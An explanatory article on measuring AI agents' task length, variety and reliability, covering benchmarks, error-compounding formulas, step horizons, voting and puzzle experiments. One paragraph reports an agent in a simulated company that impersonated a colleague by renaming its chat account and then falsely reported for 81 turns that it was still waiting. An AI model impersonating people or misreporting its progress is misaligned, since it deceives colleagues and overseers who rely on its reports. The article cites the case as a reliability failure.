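# How many steps and kinds of task AI systems can handle in one run, and how this is measured

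## What counts as one run, and three ways to measure range

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Current agents carry out hundreds of operations in a single attempt at a task and combine different kinds of work, such as searching, calculating, programming and writing to people, but their reliability is uneven. On the 108 desktop-computer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, and the average task involved 2.44 applications or online services.

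Reaching a correct result is less certain. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 50 tasks modelled on a payments company's procedures, and counted an attempt as a success only if the agent reached the goal without breaking a rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 40.0% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model listed on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard, passes 47.5% of the long professional tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026).

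AI systems gained this kind of range only recently. In customer service, for example, Zhao and colleagues describe early systems that matched a question against a list of prepared answers, later ones that could follow a conversation within categories their designers had fixed in advance, and present agents that look up policies, plan and change accounts. Large language models made it possible for one system to do many tasks, such as translating, summarising and answering questions, though at first only on a very small scale. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, puts GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at tasks that take a person somewhere between half a second and three seconds. Developers then built agents by running such models in a loop. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes how a design called ReAct let the model choose an action at every step, CodeAct let it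 write code that combines many actions, and later systems added subagents, which are further agents that the first one can call on. Agents now also use systems built for one task as tools. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents operate specialist models for galaxy images, DNA and RNA. These specialists still beat a general model working alone, but on astronomy questions the general model had already overtaken the specialist.

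### From a single answer to a loop

A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final output, with no human help in between. The simplest run is a single call to a model that answers immediately, such as when it is asked which of two prices is lower.

A model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This lets it complete several dependent steps in one call, such as converting a currency, adding the freight and then comparing the totals. Within that call, it can use only facts that are in the prompt or that it learned in training. If the freight charge is missing, the model has to guess it or say that it is missing.

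An agent acts, observes the result and acts again until it delivers an answer or its budget runs out. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the single call as the limiting case of an agent, with one turn and no interaction with anything outside itself, which puts all three levels on one scale. Agents don't have to write out their reasoning in this loop. Wiedmann and colleagues ran some agents that acted without written reasoning, some that discarded it after each step and some that kept it.

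A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot open a file. The software that gives it memory and tools is called a harness, or scaffold. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning to the model and everything else to the harness. *Agents' Last Exam* describes the cycle that the harness follows. The harness loads the instructions and the list of tools, assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a finished answer, the run ends. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and compresses the conversation if it has passed a set length. The cycle then starts again.

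The threshold exists because long tasks overflow the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at one call and serves as the agent's short-term memory. When earlier text is compressed, the summary can leave out why a repair failed, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement acknowledges, and Codex now lets that model keep notes and search its earlier windows instead. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes single steps as manageable and attributes the whole difficulty of long tasks to agents losing track of what the task requires, what they have finished and what they have found out. A run can therefore span several context windows and still count as one, provided nobody steps in.

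Because the harness affects scores so much, a score describes a model and a harness together, and it should be based on repeated attempts. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, about 54% of the variation in scores came from rerunning the same setup, so one impressive run is weak evidence of what an agent usually does.

Work done by a team of agents counts as many runs. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to produce a working prototype operating system. The total number of steps in such a project reflects how well the job can be divided and how well one model directs others, but it doesn't measure how long a single agent can sustain a chain of dependent work.

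Repeated steering breaks up a run for a different reason, since each correction can rescue work that had gone wrong. The coding sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) averaged about seven user messages each. One of the longest ran for more than 1,000 agent steps but included 27 user messages, very roughly one every 40 steps. Messages that are part of the task don't count as steering, unlike those from a supervisor who inspects half-finished work and sends it back. The simulated customers in *BizAgentBench*, for example, answer questions and approve payments as real customers would.

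### Length, variety and coverage

Suppose a small manufacturer asks an agent to find suppliers of aluminium brackets on the web, compare them in a spreadsheet, write a script that updates the comparison when exchange rates change, and draft an email to the best supplier. The agent makes 8 searches, opens 20 pages, edits the spreadsheet 6 times, writes and tests the script in 4 operations, and drafts the email in 2.

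The length of this run is 40 steps, or perhaps three hours if measured by the time a purchasing assistant who can program would need. Its variety is four kinds of work: web research, spreadsheet work, programming and correspondence. Coverage is the number of different subjects or occupations a system can handle when each task gets its own run. This run is a single purchasing task, so it adds little to a measure of coverage. For example, we can't tell from it whether the same agent can summarise a laboratory report.

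A tester could split the request into four and give the agent correct inputs for each part. The results would cover the same four skills, but each run would test only one of them, and the agent would no longer have to use its own output from one part in the next. If it misread a price on the eleventh web page, it would get only that part wrong, whereas in the undivided run the error would carry into the spreadsheet, change the ranking and send the email to the wrong firm.

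Published test sets differ in which of these they test. Among the sets that *ShellBench* (2026) surveys, OfficeBench tests variety within a run, with 300 office tasks that chain together documents, spreadsheets, calendar and email. GDPval tests coverage by comparing finished pieces of work from 44 occupations with those of professionals. *OSWorld 2.0* tests both to some degree, since its tasks span seven professional domains and 75.9% of them use two or more applications. The remaining quarter are still long because they require deep use of one program.

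The number of tools in a test set is the number the agent must choose from, which can be far more than it uses in one run. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) lists 15,294 different tools for the test set TOUCAN and 1,250 for Toolathlon, but an average run makes about 3.2 tool calls in TOUCAN and about 13.5 in Toolathlon. A run of three calls can use at most three tools, so TOUCAN is a hard test of tool selection but a weak test of length or variety.

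### Why one run has several lengths

Steps are the natural unit of length, but testers often count something easier to log: turns, tool calls, or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). These do not move together. A model may request several tools in one turn, and a long document costs many tokens to read but only one call to open. *Interlock* (2026) compares runs on its own collection of practice tasks with runs on an earlier collection, ClawGym:

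| Average per run | ClawGym | *Interlock* (2026) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14,940 | 84,293 | 5.6 |
| Turns | 11.92 | 27.63 | 2.3 |
| Tool calls | 14.76 | 42.10 | 2.9 |

Whether the newer tasks are twice as long or more than five times as long depends on the column.

Clock time also depends on the speed of the model and of the computers that run it. On a subset of *OSWorld 2.0* that works offline, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but that figure doesn't show how many steps or agents the work took.

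None of these units distinguishes useful work from wasted effort. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes and made two changes to the outside world, both of them mistakes.

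Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, because repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. *BizAgentBench* allows an estimate of the difference because each of its tasks comes with a reference solution that passes every check. These solutions average 111.8 tool calls, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191.3. Nearly all the extra calls were document searches and reads (43.3 per run, against 11.5 in the reference solutions) and database queries (111.1 against 59.2). The number of actual business operations was about the same. GLM-5.3-Flash matched DeepSeek's success rate with an average of 118.3 calls, and a large Qwen model averaged 216.4 calls and succeeded once in 150 runs.

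Many of DeepSeek's successful runs needed the extra calls. Its success rate fell from 43.3% to 26.7% when Zhao and colleagues recounted the results as if every run had stopped at twice the reference length. Still, a large step count alone is poor evidence of ability. The 318 calls per task on *OSWorld 2.0* are also a realised length, for one model at its highest reasoning setting. The time people take on those tasks, a median of about 1.6 hours, is better evidence that the tasks are long.

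Human working time has the advantage that it depends on the task, so it stays the same however badly an agent performs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used it to define the time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that an agent completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the easy misreading of this measure as the time an agent can work unattended, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete.

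Human time also can't simply be added up across separate tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one without talking to each other. A task counts as long only if it is hard to divide this way. In debugging a complex system, for example, each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The supplier request contains both kinds of work. Twenty people could each read one of the twenty web pages, but the ranking, the script and the email have to come afterwards, and small errors at any point compound through the later steps.

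### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

Most of the figures above come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every system. Results depend on the scoring rule as much as on the tasks. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) ran agents on 97 multi-stage scientific workflows and gave credit for partial progress as well as for complete delivery. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but agents passed only 3.1% to 20.6% of workflows in full. The full-pass rate is the relevant measure of how much an agent can finish in one run.

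A human baseline is the time or score of people who attempted the same tasks. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Other baselines count actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

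A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is saturated. The six models that OpenAI compares all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, but they range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a command line. Saturation can also give a false idea of a system's range. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised edition of the first OSWorld, whose tasks took people about two minutes, but completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The leaderboard kept by Steel, a software company, has since listed Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of the August 2026 release of *OSWorld 2.0*, although Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run.

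## What error rates imply about long chains of steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, it will complete about 90% of 10-step runs but only 37% of 100-step runs. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta, used this kind of arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". He repeated the argument in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). If each token has a chance e of leading outside the set of correct answers, he argued, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He called the problem unfixable without a major redesign.

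The same algebra applies to an agent's steps. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The 40-step supplier request described earlier would succeed 67% of the time at a step accuracy of 99%, and 13% at 95%.

### From step accuracy to step horizon

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how long a run can get before success drops to a chosen rate s. They set p^H = s and took logarithms of both sides, which gives H ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

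H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H is the step horizon. A few values show how quickly it grows:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An extra percentage point therefore adds more steps when p is already high. Raising p from 80% to 90% adds between three and four steps to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600.

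Slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long ones. Suppose a model's accuracy per step improves from 99.46% to 99.73%. On a test of 500 single steps, it would go from about three wrong answers to one or two, a change that is easy to mistake for noise. Yet its horizon would double from 128 steps to 256. Sinha and colleagues show that a horizon can keep doubling at regular intervals, as Kwa and colleagues observed for software tasks, while gains in step accuracy shrink.

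This is the same formula LeCun uses, but here it supports a different conclusion. At any fixed nonzero error rate, the chance of success tends to zero as runs get longer. But real tasks have a finite length, so the practical questions are how low the error rate is and whether it keeps falling.

### Changing accuracy and recoverable errors

The formula holds only if step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes a version of LeCun's slides that states the independence condition. Brando Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* and asks whether real systems meet the conditions.

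Step accuracy changes during a run. In laboratory experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models that answered without reasoning first got worse as a run went on, partly because the text they were working from included their own earlier mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering weren't affected by those mistakes. Where accuracy falls like this, the formula overestimates how well the model will do. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different mechanism for failures on repetitive work such as arithmetic, in which small errors in attention, the part of a model that weighs earlier text, add up until they cross a threshold. Their law has two parameters, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It matched the accuracy of two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, but not all.

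The formula can also underestimate how often long outputs are correct. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are unlikely to be wrong, because grammar and the preceding text largely determine them. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended meaningfully on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and errors in the rest are negligible, the whole answer will be correct about 40% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000.

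If the number of risky tokens grows in proportion to length, success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues' argument requires that number to grow more slowly than length, or to stop growing once the main decisions have been made. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. The argument is also harder to apply to agents, because their steps are whole operations rather than single tokens. For example, a longer purchasing task may well involve reading more prices, and each one matters.

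Recovery from errors changes the arithmetic much more. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, in which an agent that is off track has some chance of getting back at each step. If the agent goes off track with probability 0.01 per step and recovers with probability 0.2 per step, the share of time it spends on track in a long run settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%. Without recovery, it would have less than a 1% chance of still being on track after 500 steps.

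An agent can correct some errors, such as a wrong price in a spreadsheet, but it can't undo others, such as an email sent to the wrong supplier. Only unrepaired errors compound. If the agent repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do any harm, a 1% error rate behaves like a 0.1% rate, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, not counting the steps spent on repairs.

### Checks, retries and votes

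A check helps to the extent that it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses this in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If a check accepts a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, passing it multiplies an answer's odds by β/α, provided the check's errors are independent of the errors it is meant to catch.

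Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right, and a check accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 98.8% are correct. If the agent repeats each step until its answer passes, its 50% horizon (the number of steps it can complete without error half the time) rises from 7 to about 60, with an average of 1.16 attempts per step. Adding a second, independent check of the same quality would raise the horizon to about 560 steps.

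A formal proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so α is close to zero and the gain is very large. A model that rereads its own work is a much weaker check, because it may make the same mistake again. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals at every turn, one family of models improved at first but then ran out of context, and another made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

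The timing of retries also matters. At 99% step accuracy, a 690-step run succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so an agent that could test only the final result would need about a thousand full runs on average to succeed. If it could check each step perfectly and retry errors immediately, it would need only about 697 step attempts in total.

Voting is useful when no good check exists. Suppose three independent attempts at each step vote on the answer, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which gives

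p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, taking the majority of three independent answers at each step cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The 50% horizon, the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing without error, rises from 69 to about 2,330, using three times as many calls. The benefit shrinks quickly with weaker models. At p = 0.6 the majority is right 65% of the time, and at p = 0.5 voting changes nothing. Below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy if the wrong answers agree with each other.

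*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give only about a 34% chance of making every move correctly, but a lead of four would give about 99%. The system completed more than a million steps without an error.

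The method needs steps small enough that the model is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, and the designers fixed these steps in advance. Each model call handled only one move. The result is therefore evidence of how reliable a harness can make a process built from unreliable calls, rather than of how long a single agent can keep working.

All of this assumes the votes are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a fifth of the errors in the three-vote example come from a badly worded instruction that misleads every attempt. Voting can't remove these shared errors, so the error rate can't fall below 0.2%, and the horizon drops from about 2,330 steps to about 316. More votes would barely help, since even an unlimited number couldn't raise the horizon above about 346 steps.

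*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when different models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that shortfall would arise anyway, because the vote gives weaker models the same weight as the best one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that when panels of models graded other models' work, the best judge did better than the panel.

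Statisticians estimate that n correlated votes are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones. Arbuzov and colleagues expect voting to help with slips in reasoning, which vary between attempts, but not with missing knowledge, which produces the same mistake every time.

### Ord's half-life model

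Real tasks rarely come with an agreed number of steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore applied the same reasoning to the time a person would need for the task. In his model, an agent that has not yet failed has a constant chance of failing in each further minute of that time. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard rate. Because the rate is constant, each agent has a half-life T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it completes a task of human length t with probability 0.5^(t/T).

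The half-life is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. For an 80% chance of success, the task must be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, times as long as the half-life, which is also the ratio between the two columns of step horizons above. For 99%, it must be about 1/70 as long as the half-life.

Most published ratios are lower. Ord cites horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, and considers this within the margin of error. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) fitted slopes to METR's data that imply ratios of about 0.27 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5.

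Ratios below 0.322 look like evidence that the hazard falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate for this view after a reanalysis with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, and lower values mean a falling one. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

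But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of 20 minutes for half of the tasks and three hours for the other half. Overall, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes and the 80% horizon about 12.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The average hazard falls over time because runs on the hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly runs on the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

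METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on each of six runs, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result every time.

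The ratio also depends on the fitted curve. METR reads both horizons off one logistic curve for each model, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement, and any error in the curve's steepness carries over into the ratio. The choice of curve matters far more at high reliability. Ord notes that a Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

Zhao proves that a single success curve of this kind can't show that the hazard declines within tasks, however precisely testers measure it. Repeated runs add information, because two runs of the same task will agree more often if tasks differ widely in difficulty. When Zhao used repeated runs to separate changes in the hazard within tasks from differences in difficulty between tasks, no model showed clear evidence of a declining hazard. In METR's first data release, the results for five leading models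 suggested a rising hazard. In the second release, the main analysis suggested the same for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

Even a rising hazard would have two possible explanations. Errors might compound within a run, or a task's difficulty for an agent might grow faster than the time a person needs to complete it. Telling these apart requires experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

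## Laboratory experiments on the number of steps

If a tester makes a task longer and changes nothing else, any rise in the error rate must come from the length. Such experiments use artificial tasks such as sums and puzzles, because few real tasks come in both a 10-step and a 1,000-step version.

The results depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it must complete all the intermediate steps in the pass that produces the answer. Writing out its reasoning lets it record intermediate results and use them in later passes.

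### Answers without written reasoning

The 2026 study *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without a chain of thought (CoT) on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5's 50% time horizon was about three minutes of human work, with a wide 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The time horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

GPT-6 Astra does much better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, based on a run in September 2026, puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra got at least 98% of the answers right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. A curve fitted to the real short-answer results gave 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and an assumed score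 of zero, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, it would be about 40 minutes. The raw scores are firmer evidence of progress. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher.

Most of these benchmarks differ in subject as well as length, so a horizon in minutes can't be converted into a number of steps. One exception is a task that chains lookups. Astra made no errors on it, even with ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

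A model that is not allowed to write out its reasoning can still do some extra computation before it answers. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but the model can do some computation at each of them.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns values between −99 and 99 to a set of five-letter words. At each turn the tester names one or more words, and the model must look up their values, add them to a running total and report the new total. For example, if the tester names "apple" (34), "river" (−12) and "stone" (7) in three successive turns, the correct answers are 34, 22 and 29.

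Seven open models first received one word per turn, with instructions to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters), saw its chance of a faultless run fall below 50% within 15 turns. Falling to 50% after 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. At a constant accuracy of 99%, it would take 69 turns.

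Larger models completed more steps, although most of the smaller ones could do a single step. The prompt supplied all the knowledge the task required, so the larger models' advantage here was greater reliability.

Accuracy per turn also fell as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall wasn't just the effect of carrying an old mistake forward. Accuracy may have fallen because the text became too long for the model to handle well, or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely.

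To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when none were wrong, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

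Increasing model size helped with long histories but not with errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations, or that the models may have treated each turn more independently because the harness deleted their reasoning from earlier turns.

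Models that didn't reason did better when given only the most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But a purchasing agent given only its last few steps would lose prices it still had to compare.

The type of step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of Qwen3 models but scored the parts of each step separately, including whether the model kept a counter correctly. The models kept the counter correctly when nothing was inserted into the context, but the paper draws no conclusion from this because a model can do it just by continuing a pattern.

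### Thousands of steps in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested got past six, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With reasoning, the numbers were far higher:

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
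| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps, and Gemini's to about one in 540. Several newer generations of models have appeared since these tests, so the figures describe what models could do in 2025, not the current limit.

Sinha and colleagues had a Gemma model answer many times and took the majority answer, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought would. This improved the model's performance only slightly. On this task, working through the steps in order helped more than repeatedly guessing the total.

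How the steps are divided into turns also affects the result. With the total number of steps held constant, Qwen3-32B did worse with many turns of few words each. Gemma3-12B did best with either the fewest or the most words per turn, and badly in between. A model therefore has no single step limit, even on one simple task.

Addition is an imperfect test of sequential work because a model can add numbers in any order and could in theory learn to add them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried a harder version in which each word stood for a two-by-two matrix and the model had to multiply the matrices. Models that answered immediately couldn't multiply even two matrices, but as with addition, reasoning first let models handle much longer chains.

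A more recent experiment used steps that depend more strictly on one another. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model worked through MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, in a chain of 196 dependent tool calls. This is a demanding test because one wrong bit along the way would almost certainly change the fingerprint. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of that length would succeed only about 14% of the time. However, the system guarded against arithmetic errors by working out each basic operation several times and comparing the answers.

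### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known experiments on length used puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose solutions a program can check move by move:

- Towers of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n disks, or 255 moves with eight disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a single row swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
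- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- Blocks World, which requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models were more accurate. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In Towers of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

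Two other results seemed to point to a problem with reasoning itself. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the solution method for Towers of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same size. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have trouble carrying out exact procedures.

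Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures came from the design of the tests. His three main objections have held up to different degrees.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people, which are impossible to solve. They later limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves to solve.

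*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It found that the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty on this puzzle. The model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four people, which can take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer moves but has very few sequences that work.

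Output limits explain much less. Lawsen argued that long lists of moves might not fit in the space available, and cited a model that stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long". But at his estimate of 10 tokens per move, a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and a 64,000-token limit would allow 12 or 13 disks. He acknowledged that the collapse comes well before that and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

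But Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, whereas a model that had only stopped early would leave a short list of correct ones. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also made output limits much less of a constraint by asking for only a few moves at a time from the current position, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks. In the tests reported in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used up to eight disks, models had 30,000 tokens and none ran out.

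Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a precise estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without working anything out. Both points can be true, since an agent with a command line should write the program, but its success doesn't show how many moves it could work out unaided.

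### Failures of execution and failures of planning

Sinha and colleagues interpret the Hanoi results as failures of execution. The models make many correct moves before the first wrong one, which suggests they know the method. This would also explain why putting the method in the prompt didn't help. The running-sum experiment supports this view, since models failed there even though they had the whole plan and needed only to look up numbers and add them.

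Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. Raju and Netrapalli tested models on eight repetitive tasks, including Towers of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. Assuming that every token has the same, independent chance of error fitted the results poorly. Their alternative, in which attention errors accumulate, predicts accuracy close to 100% on short tasks and a drop on longer ones. Under this explanation, accuracy would appear to collapse as puzzles got larger, even though the AI model used the same method throughout.

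Accumulated errors can't explain every failure. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete an 11-move River Crossing puzzle about 90% of the time, so failures at that length suggest trouble finding a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a clearer case of this when they had two copies of Gemini take turns at Towers of Hanoi. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without reaching the solution.

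Length alone also makes it hard to explain where the first error occurs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Random choice between possible tokens isn't the main cause of the errors either. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most likely token, and it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of them. Some of its mistakes must therefore have been its most likely output, and repeating the same step wouldn't reliably correct such mistakes.

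Execution errors therefore better explain the running-sum result and much of the Hanoi result, while River Crossing also tests the ability to find a plan.

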